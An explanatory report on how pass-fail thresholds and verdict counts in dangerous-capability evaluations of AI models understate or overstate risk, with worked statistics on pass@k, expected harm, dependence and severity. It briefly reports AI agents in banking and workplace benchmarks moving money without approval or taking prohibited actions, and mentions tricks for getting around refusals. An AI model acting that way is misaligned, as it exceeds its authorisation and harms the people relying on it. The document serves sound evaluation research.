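# How pass-fail thresholds on AI capability tests can misstate overall risk

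## What do dangerous-capability tests measure, and where does pass or fail come in?

A dangerous-capability test measures how well an AI model performs work that could contribute to severe harm, such as developing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. AI developers run these tests before releasing a new model, and often while training it. Government institutes and independent organizations run them too. The usual subjects are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and AI research that a model carries out on its own, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

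Dangerous-capability tests concern very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for testing its models and deciding what protections they need, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody can safely stage such an event, so testers measure skills that an attacker would need and infer the danger from them. The inference takes several steps, and at each one someone may replace a number with a yes or a no.

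### The main kinds of test

Question sets, which researchers usually call benchmarks, are the quickest tests to run. OpenAI used one for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published safety account of that model. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the set's 322 questions, which are about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Scores are easy to compare between models, but answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it.

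In an agent task, the model receives a goal and a set of software tools and works through many steps without help. Cybersecurity testers often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a program or computer to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* describes a typical setup, in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 on 71 exercises, from novice to expert difficulty. Each model made ten attempts at each exercise. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag, exceeded the amount of text it could process at once, or used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

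Such exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion combines many, so testers also build simulated networks. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. UK AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

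In expert red teaming, specialists act as attackers, try to get dangerous help from the model, and judge what they obtain. They can follow up on a promising answer, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. The result is often a written opinion, which is harder to compare across models than a score.

Human uplift trials measure how much a model adds to a person's ability. Researchers give one group access to the model and another only ordinary resources, such as the internet, and compare their performance. The results can depend heavily on the task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153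 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. The two results are compatible because the physical work involves more than a written protocol. However, the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the stronger models available since.

Every kind of test also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (additional training) that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. When UK AISI read the records of its capture-the-flag runs, it found that one model had declined the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The grading software had marked these as failures, although the model might have been able to solve the exercises. To avoid this problem, developers often test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse. Even then, OpenAI treats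 any single round of results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users keep finding better techniques after release.

### From a single attempt to a capability level

In a hypothetical cybersecurity test, a model attempts each of 40 tasks ten times. For one task, it receives a command line and the address of a test server that runs outdated software. It must break in and read a file that contains a flag.

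**Grading the attempt.** The grader compares the model's answer with the flag and records a success or a failure. A model that breaks into the server but runs out of budget just before opening the file gets the same grade as one that never found the server. All-or-nothing grading is natural when the answer is a flag, but in other tests it is a choice. On the virology questions in the GPT-6 Astra card, a response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. On The Last Ones, the count of 3 completed attempts in 10 leaves out partial progress, which the average of 22 steps includes.

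Suppose the model finds the flag in three of its ten attempts. The testers would then estimate the task's success rate, which is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, at 30%.

**Combining the attempts into a task verdict.** The testers have ten grades for the task and may want one result. *Scoring Metrics*, a page in the manual for UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, lists the options. By default, the software takes the mean of the grades, which preserves the 30%. A tester can instead take the highest grade, so that any success counts as a pass, take the grade that more than half of the attempts received, or pass the task if at least a chosen number of attempts succeeded. The manual also includes sample code that calculates the share of items scoring at or above a cut-off, which is 0.5 by default.

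Three successes in ten attempts count as a pass under the any-success rule but a fail under a majority rule. The difference can be large across a whole test. Suppose the model solves 10 of the 40 tasks in nine out of ten attempts, solves 14 (including the server task) in three out of ten, and never solves the other 16.

| How the testers combine ten attempts | Result on the server task | Score on the 40-task test |
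|---|---|---|
| Any success is a pass | Pass | 24 of 40, or 60% |
| More than half must succeed | Fail | 10 of 40, or 25% |
| Mean of at least 0.5 is a pass | Fail | 10 of 40, or 25% |
| No verdict, keep the mean | 0.3 | 33% |

The majority rule and the 0.5 cut-off give the same result here, but they can differ. If exactly five of ten attempts succeed, the task passes under the cut-off, but Inspect's majority rule gives it no score because neither grade has more than half of the attempts.

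Published figures use different rules for counting a task as solved. When UK AISI tests models before release, its main reported statistic is the share of tasks solved at least once in a given number of attempts, a form of pass@k. By that measure, the newest models from the two developers in its study each solved 55% of the 71 exercises. An exercise solved once counts the same as one solved ten times.

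**Comparing the test score with a threshold.** An indicative threshold is a score, set in advance, that a developer treats as a sign, not proof, that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Developers often use the performance of human experts as a guide when setting it. If the threshold for the invented test is 50%, the same 400 attempts put the model above it under the any-success rule and below it under each of the other rules.

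A developer usually runs several tests in each area of danger, then decides whether the model has reached a capability level, which is a degree of dangerous ability that the developer's safety policy defines and ties to stronger safeguards. In practice, the number of tests above their thresholds is one piece of evidence among several, and the developer doesn't simply require a set number, such as two out of four. OpenAI bases the decision on test scores together with "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and an internal advisory group can ask for deeper investigation before the decision is made. The count may still feature prominently in the published reasoning. For example, OpenAI cited three biological tests out of four above their thresholds in treating GPT-6 Astra as "High" in that area.

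Under OpenAI's policy, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such rules as if-then commitments: if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, then the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Anthropic's first policy had the same structure, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, though the company rewrote it substantially in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July has a chapter on separate Risk Reports.

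### Success rate, expected harm and tail risk

A success rate measures how often something works, but not how bad the consequences are when it does. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a company's network, and one attempt in ten succeeds. In most successful attacks the company contains the damage, but occasionally the attack spreads to its customers and suppliers.

| Outcome of one attempt | Probability | Loss | Probability times loss |
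|---|---|---|---|
| The attack fails | 90% | None | $0 |
| It succeeds and the company contains it | 9% | $1 million | $90,000 |
| It succeeds and spreads | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |

The success rate is 10%, the sum of the last two probabilities. Expected harm is each outcome's probability times its severity, added up over all possible outcomes, which comes to $10.09 million per attempt. This is the average loss over a very large number of attempts, and no single attempt produces it. Tail risk is the probability of an outcome far worse than the average or the most likely one, here the 1% chance of losing $1 billion. That outcome accounts for about 99% of the expected harm, although the most likely result of an attempt is that nothing happens.

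### Capability and risk

A capability is something a model can do under given conditions. Risk also depends on who can use the model, how often they try, which safeguards are in place, and how severe the result would be. If criminals make 200 attempts of the kind just described in a year, the expected loss is about $2 billion. If safeguards stop 19 attempts in 20, ten get through and the expected loss falls to about $100 million. The model's test score could be the same in both cases. This is why OpenAI can say that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability.

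The Frontier Model Forum says that to estimate risk, an analyst would have to combine the results of an uplift trial with the number of potential attackers, the likelihood that they pursue harmful goals, and their chance of success under real conditions. It adds that no established method exists for doing this. Test conditions can also make risk look higher or lower than it is. A laboratory trial gives participants equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, which removes some of the real obstacles. But testers usually examine one model at a time, and an attacker could use the strengths of one model to cover the weaknesses of another.

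The same test score can also correspond to very different levels of danger, depending on who the attacker is. CSIS uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, including money, expertise, materials and staff. A model adds some rungs to the ladder. A novice with no laboratory may still be far below the gate with those rungs, whereas a well-equipped organization may have needed only those rungs to reach it.

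Developers' safety policies address some of these matters qualitatively. OpenAI, for instance, considers severity when it chooses which capabilities to track, and considers safeguards once a model has reached a specified capability level. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such policies typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

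The number of tests or tasks a model passes is not a substitute for such a figure. Under a majority rule, each verdict records only the most likely result of an attempt at a task. Adding up these results leaves out the less likely successes, the number of times people will try, and the severity of what follows. In the example of the 200 attacks, the most likely outcome of each attempt is no loss, so the most likely outcomes add up to zero, while the expected loss without safeguards is about $2 billion. An any-success rule can instead overstate the risk, because a task that the model solves once in ten attempts adds as much to the count as one that it solves every time.

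## What is lost when success rates are rounded to verdicts and counted?

A 50% cut-off rounds each success rate to 0 or 1, and the verdict count is the sum of these rounded numbers. Rounding does little harm when the errors are small or roughly cancel out. Neither condition has to hold in a capability test, because a model's success rates can all lie on the same side of the cut-off. For simplicity, this section assumes that the model makes one attempt at each task and that the testers know its success rates exactly. In practice, attackers can try again and testers have only estimates from a few runs, but the main effects appear without these complications.

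### Ten tasks on one side of the cut-off

If a task counts as passed only when a model's success rate reaches 50%, a model with a 45% success rate on each of ten tasks scores 0 of 10. So does a model with a 2% success rate on each task.

The expected number of successes is the sum of the success rates, which is 4.5 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. If the tasks are independent, meaning that the result on one does not change the odds on the others, the chance of failing all ten is the product of the failure rates. That is 0.55 to the tenth power, or about 0.25%, for the first model and 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, for the second. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 99.7% for the first model and 18% for the second.

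Both models get a zero because failure is the more likely result on every task, but that does not make ten failures the most likely result of ten attempts. At a 45% success rate, the most likely total is four successes, and all ten attempts fail about once in 400 times.

Under a 50% cut-off, each passed task adds between 0.5 and 1 to the expected number of successes, and each failed task adds between 0 and 0.5. On a 10-task test, a count of 0 is therefore compatible with any expected number from 0 to just under 5, a count of 5 with 2.5 to 7.5, and a count of 10 with 5 to 10. The range is always half as wide as the number of tasks, so a longer test does not narrow it relative to the test's length. If a model has a 45% success rate on each of 100 tasks, the count is 0 and the expected number of successes is 45.

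The count can also rank models in the wrong order. A model with a 55% success rate on six tasks and 0% on the other four has a count of 6 but only 3.3 expected successes, while the model with 45% on all ten tasks has a count of 0 but 4.5 expected successes.

Counting verdicts can also misstate progress over time. Imagine four successive versions of a model, with success rates of 2%, 20%, 45% and 55% on all ten tasks. Expected successes rise from 0.2 to 2, then to 4.5 and 5.5, but the verdict counts are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The counts show no progress during the two largest improvements, then a sudden jump at the smallest. A cut-off of 40% would have put the jump one version earlier. Researchers in epidemiology often split a measurement such as body weight into "high" and "low". Heavner, Phillips and colleagues (2010) complain in *Dichotomization* that analysts often report the result for one cut-off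 "as if no other cutoffs were investigated or even possible".

Rounding errors sometimes cancel. Five tasks at 30% and five at 70% give a count of 5, which matches the expected number of successes, even though rounding changes every rate by 30 percentage points. In the 40-task cybersecurity test described earlier, the errors only partly cancel. Rounding up the ten tasks at 90% adds 1, and rounding down the 14 tasks at 30% removes 4.2, so the majority rule gave a count of 10 when the expected number of successes is 13.2.

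Reporting the average success rate avoids the rounding but also loses information. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of a set of tasks in which three quarters have a success rate of 20% and one quarter have 80%. The average is 35%, the same as for a set in which every task is at 35%. Under a 50% cut-off, a quarter of the tasks pass in the first set and none in the second. The average can also rise while performance on particular tasks gets worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model on 104 simulated banking-support tasks before and after additional training. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed rate fell on 28 of the tasks, although chance could explain some of the falls. If one task mattered much more than the others, neither the average nor the count of passes would show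 how the model's success rate on it had changed.

### Alternative routes and necessary steps

A verdict count can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model has a 60% success rate on each of ten tasks, all ten count as passes. But the tasks might be steps in a single plan, such as finding a way into a network, obtaining a password and reaching the right server, and the plan might fail if any step fails. If the steps are independent, the plan's chance of success is 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6%.

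| Success rate on each of ten tasks | Verdict count | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 of 10 | 0.2 | 18% | Practically zero |
| 45% | 0 of 10 | 4.5 | 99.7% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 10 of 10 | 6 | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 10 of 10 | 9.5 | Practically 100% | 60% |

Which of the last two columns is relevant depends on how the ten tasks are related. If they are alternative routes to the same goal, such as ten unrelated weaknesses in one company's network, an attacker needs only one success, and the model at 45% is almost as dangerous as the model at 95%. If they are steps the attacker must complete in sequence, the model at 95% is about a hundred times as likely to finish as the model at 60%, even though their counts are identical.

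Real plans usually mix the two. If the ten tasks form five stages, with two alternative routes through each, a model that succeeds at each task 45% of the time has about a 70% chance of getting through one stage and a 16.5% chance of getting through all five. At 60% per task, the chance of getting through all five is 42%. The verdict counts are still 0 and 10, which exaggerates the difference between the two models in this arrangement. A reader who has only the counts and does not know how the tasks fit together cannot tell which of these situations applies.

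Multiplying a model's average success rate across the steps of a task can understate its chance of completing the whole task. In UK AISI's simulated corporate network, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, and finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. If every step were an independent task with a 69% success rate, the chance of completing all 32 would be about six in a million. The 69% is too low because it includes attempts that stopped early and never reached the later steps. The right rate to multiply is the chance of completing each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. If that chance is a little over 96% at every step, the chance of completing all 32 is about 30%.

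Researchers can measure such rates by starting the model at each stage separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 for tasks related to self-proliferation, meaning a model's ability to spread and sustain copies of itself. They divided each task into milestones, prepared the state a successful agent would have reached at the start of each one, and ran the agent ten times from there. On a task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues combined these results to get an upper estimate of less than one in 2,700 for the chance of completing the whole task.

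That estimate is more informative than a verdict of "0 of 4 milestones" because it accounts for the model needing all four. But it depends on the prepared states being a fair substitute for the ones the agent reaches by itself. For example, an agent that wrote its own code in the second stage may find the third stage easier than an agent that inherits someone else's. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also cites Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that milestone estimates can understate how often a model completes the task from start to finish. A very low product of step-by-step rates is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

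### Severity

A verdict count gives every task the same weight. Expected harm instead weights each task by the severity of a success:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Here p is the success rate on a task and s is the loss that a success causes. Rounding every p to 0 or 1 and setting every s to 1 reduces this formula to the verdict count.

A task's severity can matter far more than its success rate. In an invented example, nine of the ten tasks, such as taking over one person's email account, are easy for the model and cause minor losses. The tenth is an attack on a company that supplies software to thousands of others.

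| Task | Success rate | Loss from a success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mild tasks | 90% each | $10,000 each | $81,000 in total |
| One severe task | 2% | $50 million | $1 million |

The model passes nine of the ten tasks, but the one it fails accounts for more than 92% of the expected harm. The success rates in the table differ by a factor of 45, while the losses differ by a factor of 5,000. Ignoring severity therefore distorts the risk estimate more here than rounding the success rates does.

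A developer who judges safeguards by the verdict count can also choose the one that prevents less harm. A safeguard that cuts the success rate on the nine mild tasks from 90% to 40% lowers the count from 9 to 0, but it prevents only $45,000 of expected harm, about 4% of the total. Another safeguard, which cuts the success rate on the severe task from 2% to 1%, prevents $500,000 of expected harm and leaves the count at 9.

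Nobody has reliable dollar figures for most dangerous-capability tests. But if experts agree only that one task is at least a thousand times as serious as another, that is enough to rule out counting the two equally.

Failed attempts can also cause harm, which a pass-fail grade doesn't record. An intruder who never finds the target file may still crash the server. Tests of ordinary office work contain comparable cases. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated banking tasks, some of which required approval before the agent moved money. In 41 attempts, an agent went ahead without approval or paid an amount other than the approved one. All 41 scored zero, the same as an attempt that accomplished nothing. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated workplace, the best agent had both successful and failed runs on 32 tasks. On half of these tasks, at least one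 failed run included a prohibited action. Neither test measures catastrophic misuse, but the same problem applies there, so the formula needs a term for every outcome that causes a loss, including those the grader marks as failures.

### When tasks succeed or fail together

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that tasks are independent. This assumption is often doubtful, because tasks in the same test tend to draw on the same skills and an attacker usually faces the same safeguards on all of them.

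In the extreme case, all ten tasks succeed or fail together. For example, a model might refuse harmful requests unless the attacker uses a particular trick, which works on 45% of days. On those days the model completes all ten tasks, and on the other days it completes none. The success rate on each task is still 45%, and the expected number of successes is still 4.5. But the chance that all ten succeed is now 45%, compared with 0.03% if the tasks were independent.

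Partial dependence lies in between. If a common factor, such as the quality of the attacker's equipment, sets the success rate on every task at either 80% or 10%, with equal probability, the average is again 45%.

| How the tasks are related | Verdict count | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 of 10 | 4.5 | 99.7% | 0.03% |
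| A common factor sets the rate at 80% or 10% | 0 of 10 | 4.5 | 83% | 5.4% |
| A common factor decides every task | 0 of 10 | 4.5 | 45% | 45% |

When attempts tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all of them succeed is higher, but the chance that at least one succeeds is lower. This dependence greatly helps an attacker who must complete ten steps, but it hurts one who needs only one of ten routes, because ten routes that all rely on the same trick are worth no more than one.

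The risk also depends on whether losses simply add up. If every success costs $1 million regardless of the others, the expected loss is $4.5 million in all three rows of the table. But all ten successes together might disable a region's power supply, at a cost of $1 billion instead of $10 million. The expected loss would then be about $4.8 million if the tasks are independent and $450 million if a common factor decides them all. Such compounding harm is a major reason to care about tail risk, which neither the verdict count nor the average success rate measures.

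Published results show that successes cluster. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten instances of each of various types of business task. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall success rate of 78.7%. If each instance had been an independent draw at that rate, the agent would have succeeded on all ten instances for about 9% of the types. It did so for 40.6%. The clustering depended on the kind of work. Agents that worked through a command line were fairly consistent at placing catalog orders and filling in forms, but in the categories that required reading or calculating a displayed value, they did not succeed on all ten instances of any type.

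Here the common factor is the type of task, and the remedy is to report each type separately. Other common factors are harder to find from test results. Testers normally run each task on its own and record its success rate. These rates show how often the model succeeded at task 3 and at task 7, but not whether an attacker who succeeded at one would also succeed at the other. To find out, testers would have to vary the suspected common factor, for instance by running every task with and without the same trick for getting around refusals. Statistical formulas do not solve this problem either. When Milletarì and Kundu calculate the uncertainty of an average, they treat the tasks as independent draws from a larger population. They point out that this assumption may not hold for tasks that are related or deliberately chosen, and dangerous-capability tasks are often both.

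### When a count loses little

A count of verdicts is still close to the expected number of successes when every success rate is near 0 or 1. If each rate is within two percentage points of 0 or 1, the count over ten tasks differs from the expected number by at most 0.2. For example, a model that succeeds 98% of the time on each of four tasks and 2% of the time on each of the other six has a count of 4 and an expected number of 4.04.

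Even then, if the tasks are independent, there is an 11% chance that the model succeeds on at least one of the six tasks it "failed". Those six contribute only 3% of the expected harm if all ten tasks would cause similar losses, but they could contribute nearly all of it if one of them would cause a catastrophe. So a count can stand in for expected harm only when success rates are close to 0% or 100% and severities are similar.

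The reader also needs to know how the tasks combine. If an attack requires only the four tasks that the model passed, it succeeds about 92% of the time, and a list of verdicts leads to the right conclusion. If the attack also requires one of the failed tasks, the four passes do little to help the attacker. The count is 4 in both cases, so even in these favorable conditions a list of the passed tasks is more useful than the count.

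Some research suggests that many success rates are close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines a pattern in which the overall failure rate on a benchmark falls unusually slowly as a model makes more attempts at each problem. This pattern can arise only if enough of the problems have very low success rates. Rounding these rates to zero changes almost nothing for a single attempt, but it is a more serious error when an attacker can try hundreds of times.

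Many tasks also give stable results when current agents repeat them. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations five times on each of 108 professional tasks and sorted the scores into fail, partial and pass. Depending on the configuration, 54% to 82% of the tasks stayed in the same band on all five runs. A single verdict probably loses little for these tasks, but for the other 18% to 46% it depended on which run the testers used.

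In other tests, agents succeed on some attempts and fail on others for a larger share of tasks. The best agent in *CoworkerBench* succeeded at least once on 84% of the 94 tasks that had three graded runs, but succeeded every time on only 50%. In Rupawalla's banking tests, four models each made eight attempts at each of 25 single-turn and 25 multi-turn tasks. In the multi-turn tasks, the agent also dealt with a simulated employee. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 9 and 22 of the 25 tasks had at least one full success and at least one failure.

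Two of those models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had similar average success rates on the multi-turn tasks (36.5% and 42.5%) but very different spreads.

| Results on 25 multi-turn tasks, eight attempts each | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Tasks with no success | 3 | 11 |
| Tasks with one to seven successes | 22 | 9 |
| Tasks with eight successes | 0 | 5 |

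Grok would be well ahead of Sol, by 22 to 14, if a tester counted tasks with any success, but Sol would be ahead by 5 to 0 if only tasks with eight successes counted. A verdict count would be a reasonable summary of Sol's results, since 16 of its 25 tasks had either no successes or eight. Grok's count would depend almost entirely on which rule the tester chose.

These figures somewhat overstate how common middling rates are, because a task can have mixed results even if its true success rate is high. A model with a 95% success rate has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in eight attempts. The tests also cover office and banking work, and the spread could be different for cyberattacks or biology. Still, the figures show that nobody should assume success rates are near 0% or 100% without checking.

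### What earlier research on cut-offs found

For decades, statisticians have studied a closely related practice called dichotomization, which replaces a measurement on a continuous scale with two groups, such as "high" and "low" blood pressure.

In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) calculated how splitting one measurement into two groups affects its correlation with another, assuming that both follow a bell-shaped distribution. A split at the average multiplies the correlation by about 0.8. The share of variation that one measurement explains in the other is the square of the correlation, so it falls to about 64% of its original value. In a study with 80 participants and a true correlation of 0.3, the split reduces the chance of detecting the relationship from 78% to 57%, the same chance as with only 50 participants and no split. The loss is greater when the cut-off is far from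 the average. At one standard deviation away, where about one person in six is in the smaller group, it is equivalent to discarding 55% of the participants.

The loss can be larger in real data. In *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, Morera, Dane’el and colleagues (2023) studied how well 612 people could read nutrition labels. Participants' health literacy scores explained 8.8% of the variation in their accuracy, but only 2.0% when the researchers replaced the scores with "low" and "high".

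*The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006), written for medical researchers, describes a problem that applies directly to capability tests. People just above and just below a cut-off appear very different although they are nearly the same, while large differences within each group disappear. With a 50% threshold, success rates of 45% and 55% get opposite verdicts, and rates of 2% and 45% get the same one. Altman and Royston prefer to keep the original scale, but add that with four or five groups the loss of information can be quite small. Five equal bands would separate 2% from 45% and put 45% and 55% together.

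Some researchers have defended dichotomization as cautious because an effect must be strong to remain visible afterwards. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues reject this defense in a review of the practice in psychology. Splitting one variable usually makes an effect look weaker, but chance can make it look stronger, and splitting two related variables can create an effect that doesn't exist. A developer who regards verdict counts as cautious makes a similar mistake. The count of 0 for ten tasks at 45% understates the danger when the tasks are alternative routes, while the count of 10 for ten tasks at 60% overstates the chance of completing a ten-step plan.

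These results apply only partly to AI tests. Cohen's percentages depend on a bell-shaped distribution, whereas success rates lie between 0 and 1 and may cluster at both ends, where a cut-off in the middle loses less information. He also calculated how well one measurement predicts another across many people. The closest equivalent would be a study of how well test results predict real-world harm across many models, and there is too little harm data for that. The 64% figure therefore should not be used in arguments about AI tests.

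*Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of patients in a coronary care unit, suggests that preset cut-offs can still be a sensible compromise when few patients have the outcome of interest. Fitting a more detailed curve to so little data can produce unstable results. The same argument would apply to a model that predicts catastrophes from test scores, because catastrophes are rare. But it is no reason to withhold the success rates, since reporting them does not require fitting a curve.

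Researchers used to summarize the literature on a question with a similar tally, called vote counting. They sorted studies into those that found a statistically significant effect and those that did not, then went with the larger group. Viechtbauer (2016), citing Hedges and Olkin (1985), explains in a lecture on combining studies that this method fails when individual studies have a low chance of detecting a real effect, and that collecting more studies does not help. If each study has a 30% chance of detecting the effect, a majority of ten studies will detect it about 5% of the time, and a majority of 100 studies almost never will. The vote therefore becomes more likely to be wrong even as evidence for the effect accumulates. Similarly, if every task on a test has a 45% success rate, adding tasks raises the expected number of successes but not the number of passes.

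A risk matrix is a table that combines a rating for how often a hazard occurs with a rating for how serious it is, and gives the pair a priority such as low, medium or high. These tables are common in engineering, public health and counterterrorism. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If the more serious hazards are less frequent, the ratings can be worse than random.

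In a small risk matrix based on Cox's example, frequency and severity are each measured from 0 to 1 and rated "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it. Two low ratings make a low risk, and one low and one high make a medium risk. A hazard with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is rated low, and its expected harm, the product of the two numbers, is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is rated medium, but its expected harm is 0.035. The matrix therefore ranks the second hazard above the first, although its expected harm is only a quarter as large.

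Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked the criticism against Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were indeed rarer. The "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix did not put any of the 12 infections in the wrong order. They had to add invented data points that fitted the general pattern to produce the reversal Cox predicted. They concluded that matrices can inform decisions but should not drive them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems and recommends abandoning matrices for fully quantitative methods. Poor design adds to these problems. According to JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, most of the papers in one review colored their matrices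 inconsistently, so that some "red" cells represented less risk than some "yellow" ones.

A verdict count is cruder than the matrices these researchers criticize. It has only two categories for probability and none for severity, so Cox's point about very different risks sharing a rating applies at least as strongly. It can also reverse the ranking of two models, as with the model that passes six tasks at 55% but has fewer expected successes than the one that passes none. The pattern that makes matrices least reliable may be common in AI testing, because models tend to fail at the hardest tasks, which often have the most serious consequences. Cox's figure of 10% describes randomly chosen hazards in a typical matrix, so it is weak evidence about any particular set of AI tests.

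The international standard on risk assessment techniques, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, advises against adding up the ratings in a risk matrix. It lists among the method's limitations that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium risk. Counting passed and failed tests to describe overall risk is the same kind of addition, but a pass or fail gives less information about each item than a matrix rating does.

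## How does a low success rate turn into a high risk over many attempts?

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time scores below almost any pass threshold. But if an attacker runs the model on that task 149 times and the attempts are independent, there is a 95% chance of at least one success. Even without an attacker, rare mistakes add up with heavy use. If an AI agent makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 tasks, the mistake will probably not appear in a test of 50 runs, but it will happen about 1,000 times if customers give the agent a million tasks.

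### One success or no failures

As with ten independent tasks, the chance that every attempt fails is the product of the failure rates. For k independent attempts at one task with success rate p, the chance of at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The probability that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ. It falls as k grows, while pass@k rises.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | All 10 succeed | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
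|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | Practically zero | 2,995 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Practically zero | 149 |
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | Practically zero | 29 |
| 45% | 99.7% | Practically 100% | 0.03% | 6 |
| 99% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | 90% | 1 |

For low success rates, the number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry. If a system must never cause damage, all k runs must be clean, and the probability of that is the chance of one clean run raised to the power k. An agent that handles 99% of payments correctly has only a 37% chance of handling 100 in a row without a mistake. OpenAI applies this stricter standard when it tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. An automated attacker makes n attempts,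 and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Testers do not know p and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives too low a result on average. The curve is steeper at low rates, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. A standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues used in 2021 to evaluate code-writing models, avoids this bias. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, it calculates how often a random selection of k of those attempts would include a success:

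estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the earlier outdated server example, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 91.7%. Putting 30% into the simple formula gives 83.2%. The corresponding estimator for the chance that all k attempts succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which gives 6.7% for two attempts.

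Neither estimator works for a k larger than the number of recorded attempts. With ten runs, a tester can estimate pass@100 only by going back to the simple formula and assuming that the attempts are independent. If all ten runs fail, the estimate is zero for every k up to ten, even though a model with a 2% success rate would fail ten times in a row 82% of the time.

### Why an average success rate cannot be compounded

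The formula requires the success rate on a single task, but published results usually give an average over many tasks. Compounding that average can greatly overstate the chance that at least one of several attempts at a task succeeds.

SRE-Bench, a test OpenAI used to assess GPT-6 Astra, shows how large the error can be. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which a model receives a compiled program without the source code and has to work out what the program does, as an analyst would with malware or proprietary software. The researchers wrote 19 programs and compiled them in different ways, often with protection against analysis, to produce 262 tasks. A task counts as solved only if the model meets all six objectives.

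OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives results for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had a 56% success rate and the attempts were independent, Sol would have solved about 96% within four.

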